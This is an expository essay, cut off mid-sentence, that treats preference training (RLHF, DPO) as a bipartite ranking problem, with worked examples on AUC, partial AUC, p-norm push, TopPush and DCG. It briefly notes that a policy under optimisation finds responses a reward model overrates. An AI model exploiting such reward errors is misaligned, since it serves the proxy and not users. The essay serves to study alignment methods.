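# Is separating good outputs from bad ones the right goal for preference training?

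## Preference training as a ranking problem

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. People, or other models standing in for them, judge which answers are better, and the developer uses those judgements to adjust how the model responds. Before this stage, the developer trains the model to predict text, most of it from the internet. The resulting model is good at continuing a passage but poor at being an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain and a law on internet gambling.

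Post-training turns such a model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and train it on preferences. The newest method is to reward it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert says that models mostly learn style and hard-to-quantify tastes from preferences, though developers have also used preferences to try to make models honest and harmless.

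Many preference training methods train models to rank good responses above bad ones. Statisticians call this task bipartite ranking, and the standard measure of success is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A model can achieve a very high AUC, but this does not guarantee that it does what people want of an aligned model, which is roughly to follow its users' intentions without deceiving or harming anyone. Whether it does depends largely on which bad responses one is worried about.

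### From judgements to a trained model

A prompt is what the user types, and a response is one complete output from the model. The model samples its responses from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield many different responses, and a developer can sample as many as the budget allows. "Policy", a term from reinforcement learning, means the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

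Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that much later work starts from. They built InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, with the help of about 40 contractors, called labelers. The labelers first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. To collect preferences, the team then had a labeler rank four to nine sampled responses from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons.

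The team then trained a reward model on these comparisons. This is a second language model, altered so that it outputs one number for a prompt and a response instead of more text. The link between the numbers and the comparisons is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, with r for the reward,

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

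The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time; a lead of 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only differences count, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it until the observed choices become as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the response that the labeler preferred and y⁻ for the one the labeler rejected, that means making this loss small on average over the pairs:

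−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is close to zero when the preferred response leads by a wide margin, and it increases almost linearly as the rejected response's lead grows.

The formula is convenient, but it can fail because it assumes that a single number per response accounts for every comparison. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula requires them to choose A over C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 75%, no assignment of rewards fits all three comparisons. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a bigger model does not remove this error, because it comes from the preferences themselves.

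People also disagree about which response is better, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by labelers in the training data and 70% of those made by other labelers. So the reward is a proxy reward, an imperfect estimate of the true reward, which is how good the response really is.

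In the last step the policy practises against the reward model. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find responses that the reward model overrates, so developers add a penalty for straying from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood when the training began. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the goal is to make the following as large as possible:

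average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model.

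This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The solution gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and divided by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. If β is 1 and one response has a reward 2 higher than another, the odds shift in its favor by a factor of e², about 7.4. If β is halved, the factor becomes about 55. This solution is the target of training, though real training only approaches it.

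In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. If the best policy is a function of the reward, then the reward is a function of the best policy, and taking logs gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels whenever one compares two of them. The remaining term, β times the log of the ratio between policy and reference model, is the implicit reward. Put it into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward model's output, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

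−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

A developer can minimize this loss on a dataset of comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest on pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order.

### How a pool of responses becomes two sets

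A comparison records only that a labeler preferred one response to another. A response in the middle of the labeler's ranking wins some of its comparisons and loses others, so they don't establish whether it is good or bad. Someone has to choose a cutoff in the ranking to divide the responses into a good set and a bad set.

Developers often draw the line between good and bad outputs when they prepare the data. Annotators may rate responses from 1 to 5 or record how strongly they prefer one, but according to Lambert, developers most commonly reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected". For Llama 2, Meta kept some of the lost information by requiring a wider margin for pairs whose ratings were further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns from it.

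When a prompt has more than two responses, they can be split into a good set and a bad set. In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) score every response with a reward model, then put those above the prompt's mean score in the good set and the rest in the bad set. Their loss compares the sets as wholes and reduces to DPO when each holds one response. Because the cutoff is relative, it can produce odd labels, such as marking a response rated 8 as bad when the other two are rated 9, or a response rated 3 as good when the other two are rated 1.

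The distinction between good and bad outputs is clearer when a program can check the answer. In *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) sample many solutions to a mathematics question and give each a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The correct solutions form the good set for that question, and the incorrect ones form the bad set.

Labels can also identify specific faults. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rate each output's quality from 1 to 7 and to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether it "gives harmful advice". They used these questions for evaluation and took the training labels from the rankings. The evaluation and training labels can disagree, because labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training but were asked to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A helpful answer to a dangerous request could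 therefore be labeled good under the first instruction and bad under the second.

Once outputs are divided into a good set and a bad set, preference training is a bipartite ranking problem. *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2005) defines this as a problem in which a learner sees items from two classes, positive and negative, and has to find a function that scores positive items higher than negative ones. Its example is a search engine that should list relevant documents before irrelevant ones. In preference training, the prompt takes the place of the query, and the good and bad sets take the place of the relevant and irrelevant documents. A reward model has to score the good outputs higher than the bad ones, and so does a policy under DPO, with the implicit reward as its score.

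The losses above depend on margins as well as order, but they are still closely tied to ranking. Wills and colleagues measure accuracy as how often the implicit reward puts a pair in the order that people prefer, with half credit for ties. If the DPO loss is within ε of the lowest value any predictor could reach, this accuracy is within √(2ε) of its own best value. For example, if the loss is 0.005 above its minimum, accuracy is at most ten percentage points below its best.

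### Score, ROC curve and AUC

A score is a number used to rank responses. It may be a reward model's output, an implicit reward, or the probability the policy gives the response. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of mould in a bathroom, and a reward model scores five responses, two good and three bad.

| Response | Label | Score | Bad accepted so far | Good accepted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
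| Scrub with diluted bleach, wear gloves, open a window | good | 2.1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Paint over it, in a tidy numbered plan | bad | 1.7 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Spray with vinegar, wait an hour, wipe, run the fan | good | 1.2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner for extra strength | bad | 0.4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Some remarks on the history of tiling | bad | −0.8 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

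Suppose that a threshold moves from the top of the table to the bottom, accepting each response as it passes. The last two columns give the running count. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar signal analysis) plots the share of good responses accepted against the share of bad ones accepted. Here the curve rises immediately to one half, stays level when the bad paint response is accepted, then rises to the top with the good vinegar response and stays there. If the score separated good from bad perfectly, the curve would go straight up the left edge and then along the top.

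AUC is the area under this curve. The curve's height is one half over the first third of the width and one over the rest, so the area is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83. Counting pairs is a simpler way to get the same number. Two good and three bad responses make six good-bad pairs, and the score orders all of them correctly except one, where it places the vinegar below the paint. In general, AUC is the chance that a random good item outscores a random bad one, with ties counted as half. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5 on average.

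AUC differs from the share of items that a threshold sorts correctly. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with eight items and two scores. With the threshold at zero, each score misplaces two items, but one has an AUC of 0.75 and the other 0.5. The second AUC is lower because that score ranks its two misplaced negatives above every other item.

Doubling all the scores in the table, or moving them closer together without changing their order, does not change the curve. Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis (2021), in *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking*, note that this holds for any transformation that keeps the order. They call AUC the most popular summary of the curve and list several others, some of which give more weight to the top of the ranking. But the training described earlier depends on the size of the scores, because the solution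 to the KL-penalized objective contains exp(r/β). Two reward models with the same AUC can therefore produce different policies.

### Three meanings of "worst output"

An AUC of 0.83 is respectable for many purposes, but it is an average over pairs of responses, and the user with the mouldy bathroom receives only one response. A developer who worries about the worst response that user might receive could mean any of three things.

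The top-ranked bad response is the bad response with the highest score, which in the table is the plan to paint over the mould. The mould comes back, so the plan does no great damage, but it looks like a good answer, and the reward model scores it above a response that would have worked. Anyone who uses the score to pick a single answer, or who optimises a model heavily against it, will see this kind of failure early.

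Bad responses that the policy seldom produces are hard to measure. Suppose that once in 50,000 conversations the assistant answers the question about mould by telling the user that dirty people deserve dirty bathrooms. A sample of 1,000 responses has about a 98% chance of containing no such answer, but a service that answers a million questions a day would send out about twenty a day. Several of the faults on Ouyang and colleagues' list of yes-or-no questions also occurred too rarely for them to establish any difference between models.

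A severe response does far more harm than most bad responses. Mixing bleach and ammonia produces a poisonous gas, so the fourth response in the table could put somebody in hospital. The reward model ranks it below both good answers, so it does not lower the AUC. The label "bad" also does not distinguish it from the remarks on tiling.

Whether a response is top-ranked depends on the score, whether it is rare depends on the policy, and whether it is severe depends on what happens when a person acts on it. One response can be all three, as when a reward model gives its highest score to a fluent recipe for poison gas that the policy has hardly ever written so far. A response can also be only one of them, so a remedy aimed at one kind may not affect the others.

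### Ranking for a policy and ranking by a policy

Preference training involves two kinds of score that rank responses. A reward model's scores help train the policy, and users never see them. The policy's own likelihoods also rank responses, but they directly determine how often users receive each one, so users will receive a response with a probability of 0.3 about three times in ten.

DPO's implicit reward measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. It is easily confused with the policy's likelihood, which is used to calculate it, but the two can rank responses differently. Suppose the reference model answers the question about mould with paint 40% of the time and with diluted bleach 1% of the time, and training changes these figures to 30% and 8%. Bleach is now eight times as likely and paint a quarter less likely, so the implicit reward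 correctly ranks bleach higher, but the policy still recommends paint almost four times as often.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish reward accuracy from ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward model, or the implicit reward, orders correctly. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They tested open models of the time, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, and most had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. Those models are now old and small, and length distorts the measure because preferred responses tend to be longer and each additional word makes a text less probable. When the researchers corrected for length on one dataset, the ranking accuracy of four models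 rose from 40–42% to 53–54%, still close to chance. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, but they consider it more practical than reward accuracy because users receive samples from the policy, not from the probability ratio that defines the implicit reward.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, work out when the gap can persist. The DPO loss measures the policy's preference relative to the reference model's, so it can fall while the policy still prefers the rejected response. They treat this as a flaw in DPO but grant that the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective can have the same property. If the reference model favours the rejected response, the paint, by 40 to 1, even a perfectly trained policy prefers the bleach only if the reward gap exceeds β log 40, about 3.7β.

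Reward models and policies therefore need different tests. To test a reward model, one can collect labelled responses and check which pairs it misorders and where in the ranking the errors lie. Wills and colleagues warn against reading more than that into the same measurement for DPO, because a policy can order every pair correctly by implicit reward while both responses in a pair lose probability, and the measurement does not show where that probability went. To find out how often a policy produces bad responses, one has to sample from it or add up the probability it gives to known bad responses.

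## What AUC counts and what it overlooks

AUC depends on how many good-bad pairs a score puts in the wrong order, not on where in the ranking those mistakes fall. If a developer uses the score to pick a single answer, the position of the mistakes can matter more than their number.

### An average over pairs

Suppose a prompt has m good responses, g₁ to gₘ, and n bad ones, b₁ to bₙ. Together they form mn good-bad pairs. The pairwise ranking loss is the share of those pairs in which the good response fails to outscore the bad one:

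L = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[s(gᵢ) ≤ s(bⱼ)].

Here s is the score, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the mould example L is 1/6. If there are no ties, every pair is either right or wrong, so L = 1 − AUC. The equality fails when there are ties, because the formula counts a tie as a full mistake, while AUC counts it as half a mistake.

One can also compute AUC from ranks alone, as Clémençon and colleagues note. It equals the sum of the good responses' ranks, counted from the bottom of the list, minus m(m+1)/2, all divided by mn. The two good answers about mould have ranks 5 and 3, which gives (8 − 3)/6 = 5/6 again. Moving a good response up past one bad response therefore adds 1/mn to AUC, whether at the top or the bottom of the list.

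Two rankings of ten good and ten bad responses can have the same AUC even if only one of them puts a good response first. Suppose the first ranking has one bad response at the top, then all ten good ones, then the other nine bad ones. The second has nine good responses, then all ten bad ones, then the last good one. Each ranking misorders ten of the 100 good-bad pairs, so each has an AUC of 0.9. A developer who always takes the top response gets a bad one from the first ranking and a good one from the second.

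Each pair should contain two answers to the same prompt. Bradley–Terry training leaves rewards free to shift by a different constant for each prompt, so comparing scores across prompts may be meaningless. In *DisCO*, Li and colleagues define AUC separately for each question.

### Why training uses a smooth loss

The pairwise loss L is hard to minimize directly. A small change to the model's parameters moves the scores but usually leaves their order unchanged, so L stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters next. When two scores do change places, L jumps. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, point out that minimizing L directly often leads to NP-hard problems, which computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

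Developers therefore replace the count with a function φ(t) of the good response's lead, t = s(g) − s(b). The function is large when the good response trails and small when it leads by a wide margin. One such function is the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(t), which equals the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−t)).

A replacement loss can go wrong if minimizing it doesn't maximize AUC. Gao and Zhou call a loss φ consistent with AUC if, for every distribution of responses and labels, scores that approach the lowest possible average φ also approach the highest possible AUC. They prove that φ is consistent if it is convex and differentiable, never increases, and has a negative slope at t = 0.

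| Loss | Value at lead t | Consistent with AUC? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−t)) | Yes |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | Yes |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − t)² | Yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | No |
| Absolute | distance between t and 1 | No |

The highest possible AUC can be below 1, because labelers may accept a response one time and reject it another. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis show in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* that the best score ranks responses by their probability of getting a good label. Misordering two responses lowers AUC more the further apart those probabilities are. AUC doesn't account for harm, so the best score ranks two responses equally if labelers reject them equally often, even if one is more harmful.

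The hinge loss is inconsistent because the score gaps it favors for different pairs can conflict. Take three equally common responses that labelers call good 40%, 45% and 60% of the time. For each pair alone, the hinge loss is lowest when the better response scores exactly 1 higher. All three pairs can't have a gap of 1, because the gap between the first and third responses is the sum of the other two. The total loss is lowest when the first two responses get the same score and the third scores 1 higher, so the 45% response doesn't outrank the 40% one. The logistic loss avoids this conflict because its ideal gaps are differences in log-odds, which add up. Here they are about 0.20 between the first two responses, 0.61 between the last two, and 0.81 between the first and third.

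The conflict arises only because each response has a single score. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis allow any function that takes two responses and decides which is better, and the hinge loss works for those functions. A model that judges two responses side by side is one such function, but a standard reward model scores each response separately. The hinge loss also works for ordinary scores if each response is always good or always bad, as when a program checks the answer.

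Gao and Zhou also show that if the average logistic loss is within ε of its minimum, AUC is within 2√ε of its best value. The guarantee is much stronger when labels are certain. An average logistic loss of 0.01 then means an AUC of at least 0.985. They find that pairs are not essential, since a classifier that learns from one labelled response at a time with the exponential loss also approaches the highest possible AUC as the amount of data grows without limit.

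So there is good reason to regard logistic preference training as a way of raising AUC. The proofs cover only AUC, and they assume that the score can take any form, which is optimistic for a real model with limited data. Two scores can both come close to the minimum loss and still rank different responses first.

### One good response against a hundred bad ones

*DisCO*, by Li and colleagues, gives an example of the problem. A question has one good response, which scores 0.5, and 100 bad ones, of which one scores 0.9 and the other 99 score 0.001. The good response scores higher than 99 of the 100 bad ones, so AUC is 0.99. But the top-scoring response is bad, and if responses with higher scores are more likely under the policy, the policy produces that bad response more often than the good one.

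Pools like this come from hard questions, where a model seldom finds the right answer. The example is more extreme than Li and colleagues' own experiments, which drew eight responses per question. If only one of the eight was correct, ranking it below one of the seven incorrect responses would give an AUC of 6/7, about 0.86. The mistake is easier to notice at 0.86 than at 0.99. As the number of bad responses grows, the same mistake lowers AUC less, even though the top-ranked response is no better. Li and colleagues conclude that AUC is a poor measure when bad responses greatly outnumber good ones, and they use partial AUC instead, which concentrates on the highest-scored bad responses.

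### How much AUC guarantees about the top

Li, Jin and Zhou (2014), in *Top Rank Optimization in Linear Time*, work out exactly how far AUC and the top of the ranking can come apart. Their paper introduces TopPush, an algorithm that trains a score to place good items above the top-ranked bad one. Let T be the share of good responses that score no higher than the top-ranked bad response. Their result is

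L ≤ T ≤ min(nL, 1).

To prove these bounds, let κⱼ be the share of good responses that score no higher than the bad response bⱼ. The pairwise loss L is the average of the n numbers κ₁ to κₙ. T is the largest of them, because any good response that scores no higher than some bad response also scores no higher than the highest-scoring bad response. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so L ≤ T. None of the numbers is negative, so the largest can't exceed their sum, which gives T ≤ nL. T is a share, so it also can't exceed 1.

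In the one-against-100 example, κ is 1 for the bad response at the top and 0 for the other 99, so L is 0.01 and T is 1, exactly 100 times as large. The upper bound is therefore tight, and no better general guarantee is possible. It is tight whenever a single bad response accounts for all the mistakes, as with the plan to paint over the mould, where L is 1/6, n is 3 and T is 1/2. The lower bound is tight when every bad response beats the same share of good ones, as in the second ranking of twenty responses, where L and T are both 0.1.

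Because of the factor n, a guarantee requires a higher AUC when there are more bad responses. For AUC alone to guarantee that at least half the good responses outscore every bad one, it must be at least 0.995 with 100 bad responses and 0.99995 with 10,000. As Li, Jin and Zhou remark, a pairwise loss above 1/n is common in practice, and at that level there may be no good response above the top-ranked bad one.

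These are worst cases, and a score may do better. But the top of the ranking also gets worse as n grows under ordinary conditions. Suppose the scores of good and bad responses follow two bell curves of the same width, far enough apart for an AUC of 0.99. In a pool with 100 bad responses, the top-ranked bad one typically outscores about 20% of the good ones. With 10,000 bad responses the figure is about 70%, and with a million it is about 94%. The score and its AUC are the same in all three pools, but a larger pool has more chances for a bad response to land far out in the tail.

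The left-hand inequality is more favorable to objectives that concentrate on the top. If T is small, L must also be small, so a developer who keeps the good responses above the top-ranked bad one also gets a high AUC.

### What AUC does well

T depends on a single bad response, which may be mislabeled. Since labelers often disagree, some excellent answers will end up in the bad set. If one of them ranks first among a hundred bad responses, T jumps to 1, but AUC falls by at most about 0.01 because the other 99 bad responses still count. With ten good and ninety bad responses, AUC uses 900 comparisons, and each labeled response appears in some of them.

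Using all the pairs also makes estimates of AUC stable. Pairing each response with just one other and counting errors would give an unbiased estimate of the risk of a ranking mistake, but a noisier one. An average over all pairs in a sample is called a U-statistic, and Clémençon and colleagues use the fact that such averages have the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate.

Unlike ordinary accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the ratio of good to bad responses. If 1% of responses are good, a classifier that labels every response bad is right 99% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5. This makes AUC useful for comparing results across datasets, but it is also why AUC doesn't show the problem in the three pools above. Suppose a filter accepts 90% of good responses and 5% of bad ones. If good and bad responses are equally common, about 95% of what it accepts is good. If there are a hundred bad responses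 for each good one, only about 15% of what it accepts is good, even though the filter is at the same point on the ROC curve.

Finally, AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold score that a response must reach to pass, so two researchers with the same data and scores get the same AUC.

### Is AUC a coherent summary?

AUC reduces a ROC curve to one number, so it loses information about the curve's shape. When two ROC curves cross, the one with the larger area can be worse at almost every threshold a developer would use. The analysis by Clémençon and colleagues helps explain why. Maximizing AUC minimizes the average gap between a score's ROC curve and the best possible curve, but the largest gap may still be wide, and it may lie at the left end, where few bad responses get through.

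In the best-known objection, *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argues that AUC is a "fundamentally incoherent" measure of how well a classifier performs. Suppose a filter estimates the probability that a response is good and releases it if the estimate is high enough. The best threshold is 0.5 if releasing a bad response is as harmful as blocking a good one, and 0.9 if it is nine times as harmful. A developer who doesn't know the relative harm can average the filter's losses over a range of plausible values, using the best threshold for each.

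Hand shows that AUC amounts to such an average, but its weights come from the filter's own scores. If the filter's estimates cluster around 0.9, AUC mostly reflects the nine-to-one case, and if they cluster around 0.5, it mostly reflects equal costs. How bad it is to release a harmful response should depend on the harm, not on the filter. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. His alternative, the H-measure, applies the same weights to every classifier.

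Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold. In practice, users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one dataset may be wrong for the next. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen item, and every balance of costs, after allowing for how common each class is, is equally likely, then the expected loss is (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4. The weights on the different cost balances are then the same for every classifier.

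The reply is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the developer chooses the threshold carelessly. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4 under this rule, because many of the thresholds are poor. Someone building a safety filter will choose its threshold more carefully and will usually have some idea of the costs, so Hand's advice to fix the costs first is the better guide for filters.

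Neither argument affects the other meaning of AUC, the chance that a random good item outscores a random bad one. Flach and colleagues call that reading "undoubtedly model-independent". Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, also accept AUC as a measure of how well a score separates two classes, but object that this reading is hardly relevant to most classification problems because items seldom arrive in pairs with one known to come from each class. Preference data often do arrive in pairs, which makes AUC a more natural measure for preference training than for credit scoring or medical tests. Once the model is in use, however, a developer who picks the best of many samples needs a good response to outscore all the bad ones.

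## Objectives that weigh the top of the ranking more

Search engine developers faced this problem long before language models existed, because few users look past the first results. Aditya Krishna Menon, a machine learning researcher, calls it bipartite top ranking and adds a medical example in which doctors have time for only the few patients most likely to be ill. Researchers have proposed several objectives for such cases. Like AUC, these objectives compare good items with bad ones, but they penalize a mistake more when the bad item has a high score. They differ in how fast the penalty rises toward the top of the ranking and in which mistakes they don't penalize.

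### Two scorers

Suppose a prompt has four good responses and ten bad ones, and a developer must choose between two ways of scoring them. Scorer A ranks one bad response first, then all four good ones, then the other nine bad ones. Scorer B ranks three good responses first, then five bad ones, then the last good one, then the other five bad ones.

Of 40 good-bad pairs, scorer A misorders four and scorer B misorders five, so their AUCs are 0.900 and 0.875, and a developer who goes by AUC will choose A. But A ranks a bad response first, while B ranks three of the four good responses above every bad one. B is the better choice if the user will see only the top response.

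### Raising each error to a power

For each bad response bⱼ, let κⱼ again be the share of good responses that score no higher than it. The pairwise loss L is the average of these shares. Rudin (2009), in *The P-Norm Push*, raises each share to a power p before averaging:

(1/n) Σⱼ κⱼ^p, with p ≥ 1.

(Rudin counts good responses instead of taking shares, which only multiplies the loss by a constant.) With p = 1, the loss is L, which is 0.100 for A and 0.125 for B. With p = 2, the loss under scorer A is still 0.100, because one bad response has κ = 1 and the others have κ = 0. Under scorer B, five bad responses have κ = 1/4, which becomes 1/16 after squaring, so the loss falls to 0.031 and B now has the lower loss. The losses are equal at p ≈ 1.16, so in this example a small increase in p is enough to reverse the order.

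Suppose training can move one bad response down past one good response. This lowers the bad response's κ from 1 to 3/4 if it is at the top of A's ranking, and from 1/4 to 0 if it is one of the five offending responses in B's. Either change raises AUC by 1/40. With p = 2, however, the change at the top reduces the loss seven times as much (4² − 3² = 7, compared with 1² − 0² = 1), and with p = 4 it reduces the loss 175 times as much. Training follows the directions in which the loss falls fastest, so as p grows, it works almost entirely on moving down the highest-ranked bad responses.

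As with AUC, training needs a smooth loss in place of the count of mistakes, and Rudin uses the exponential loss. This substitution can weaken the emphasis on the top of the ranking. In one of her examples, two scorers rank fourteen items in opposite orders. One does better at the top, and the other has the higher AUC. The scorer that does better at the top has the lower loss once p reaches 3 if mistakes are counted directly, 4 with the exponential loss, and 7 with the logistic loss. A developer who picks p by counting mistakes may therefore pick a value that is too small.

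Rudin also compared values of p on public datasets, including one of simulated particle events from a gamma-ray telescope project. When she raised p from 1 to 64, AUC on new examples fell from 0.837 to 0.829, while the push loss measured with p = 16 fell by 84%. That figure overstates the gain because the sixteenth power magnifies small differences. Taking the sixteenth root of the loss reduces the fall to about 11%.

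It also matters whether the power is applied for each good response or for each bad one. Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Empirical X-risk Minimization*, defines a p-norm push that takes the share of bad responses above each good response and raises it to the power p. He notes that swapping the sums gives Rudin's original version. But Rudin gives the formula Yang uses as a way to concentrate on the *bottom* of the list, since it penalizes good responses with very low scores. With p = 2, Yang's version is 0.010 for scorer A and 0.063 for scorer B, so it favors A even more strongly than AUC does.

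### Only the top-ranked bad response

As p grows, the p-th root of Rudin's loss approaches the largest κⱼ. This is T, the share of good responses that score no higher than the top-ranked bad one. Minimizing T directly is called the infinite push, a name from a 2011 paper by Shivani Agarwal. T is 1 for scorer A and 0.25 for scorer B.

Agarwal's training method replaces the count with the hinge loss. As Rakotomamonjy (2012), in *Sparse Support Vector Infinite Push*, sets it out, the developer minimizes

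maxⱼ (1/m) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − s(gᵢ) + s(bⱼ))

plus a penalty that keeps the scorer simple. Rakotomamonjy's own contribution is to allow penalties that make the scorer rely on only a few features of each item.

This version compares every good response with every bad one and then keeps the worst bad one. TopPush, the algorithm by Li, Jin and Zhou, finds the top-ranked bad response first:

(1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(maxⱼ s(bⱼ) − s(gᵢ)),

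where ℓ is a smooth function that grows with the bad response's lead. For the same ℓ, the two give the same number, because the highest-scored bad response has the biggest lead over every good response. But TopPush needs only m comparisons instead of mn, which is four instead of 40 in the example. On 768 medical records, Li, Jin and Zhou trained a scorer in about 0.005 seconds with TopPush and in 26 seconds with the infinite push.

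In their tests on real data, the two kinds of objective also produced different scorers. On records of network traffic, ordinary logistic regression placed 22% of the positive items above every negative one, with an AUC of 0.972, while TopPush placed 63% there, with an AUC of 0.969. On spam email, a method that trains directly for AUC placed 7% of positives at the top, with an AUC of 0.970, while TopPush placed 13% there, with an AUC of 0.942. TopPush therefore put more positives at the top with a small or moderate loss in AUC, but it still ranked most spam messages below at least one legitimate message.

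### Counting part of the list

Between AUC, which counts all the bad responses, and the infinite push, which counts one, a developer can count some fraction of them. Partial AUC is the average height of the ROC curve over its left-hand part, where the share of bad responses accepted runs from 0 to β:

pAUC(β) = (1/β) ∫₀^β ROC(u) du.

If nβ is a whole number, partial AUC equals 1 minus the average of κⱼ over the nβ highest-scored bad responses. With β = 0.1, only one bad response counts, and partial AUC is 0 for scorer A and 0.75 for scorer B. With β = 0.4, it is 0.75 for both, and with β = 0.5, it is 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B. With β = 1, it is the same as ordinary AUC. Scorer B is therefore the better choice if the developer cares about less than the top 40% of bad responses, and scorer A is better if the developer cares about more.

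Narasimhan and Agarwal (2016), in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, mention biometric screening as a use for partial AUC, because letting the wrong person in is intolerable there. They point out that partial AUC is harder to train for than AUC because it counts only the bad responses near the top, and that set changes with the scores, whereas the AUC loss is a sum over a fixed list of pairs.

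Accuracy at the top sets a cut-off by the share of *all* responses that it lets through, good and bad together. Boyd, Mohri and colleagues, in *Accuracy at the Top*, define the loss as half the sum of two shares, the bad responses above the cut-off and the good responses below it:

½ · (share of bad responses above q + share of good responses below q),

where q is the score that a chosen fraction of responses exceeds. They use a fraction because a fixed number, such as the top ten, means something different when the next dataset is half the size or twice the size.

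The result can depend heavily on the cut-off. If the cut-off keeps the top three of the fourteen responses, scorer A's loss is 0.300 and scorer B's is 0.125. If it keeps four, both losses are 0.175. If it keeps five, A's loss is 0.050 and B's is 0.225, because A has all four good responses in its top five. The objective also doesn't distinguish between positions above the cut-off, so a bad response in first place adds as much to the loss as one in fifth. The objective therefore suits a developer who keeps a whole batch of responses, for instance as training data, but it suits a developer who shows the user a single answer only if the cut-off keeps very few responses.

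The cut-off moves with the scores, which makes the training problem non-convex. Boyd and colleagues get around this by trying every training item's score as the cut-off, solving one convex problem for each, and keeping the solution whose cut-off comes closest to letting through the intended fraction.

### Discounts by position

Search engineers usually measure quality with discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. It gives credit for good responses instead of charging for bad ones, and the credit shrinks with each step down the list. A response with grade y at rank r adds

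(2^y − 1) / log₂(1 + r).

A bad response has grade 0 and adds nothing to the total, but it lowers the rank of any good responses below it. NDCG, the normalized version, divides the total by the highest total any ranking could reach.

If every good response has grade 1, NDCG is 0.76 for scorer A and 0.95 for scorer B, so B rates higher, as it does under the infinite push. Moving a good response from second place to first adds 0.37 to DCG, about 30 times the 0.012 added by moving one from tenth place to ninth. The discount is still fairly gentle, because the lower places count unless the developer cuts the sum off at some rank K, as in top-K NDCG.

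DCG is the only objective here that uses grades, so it can separate an excellent answer from an acceptable one. But every bad response has grade 0, so DCG treats useless and dangerous answers the same.

Cossock and Zhang, in *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*, note that maximizing DCG directly is a non-convex problem that can be NP-hard. Rudin changes the shape of the discount to get a convex loss that is easy to minimize:

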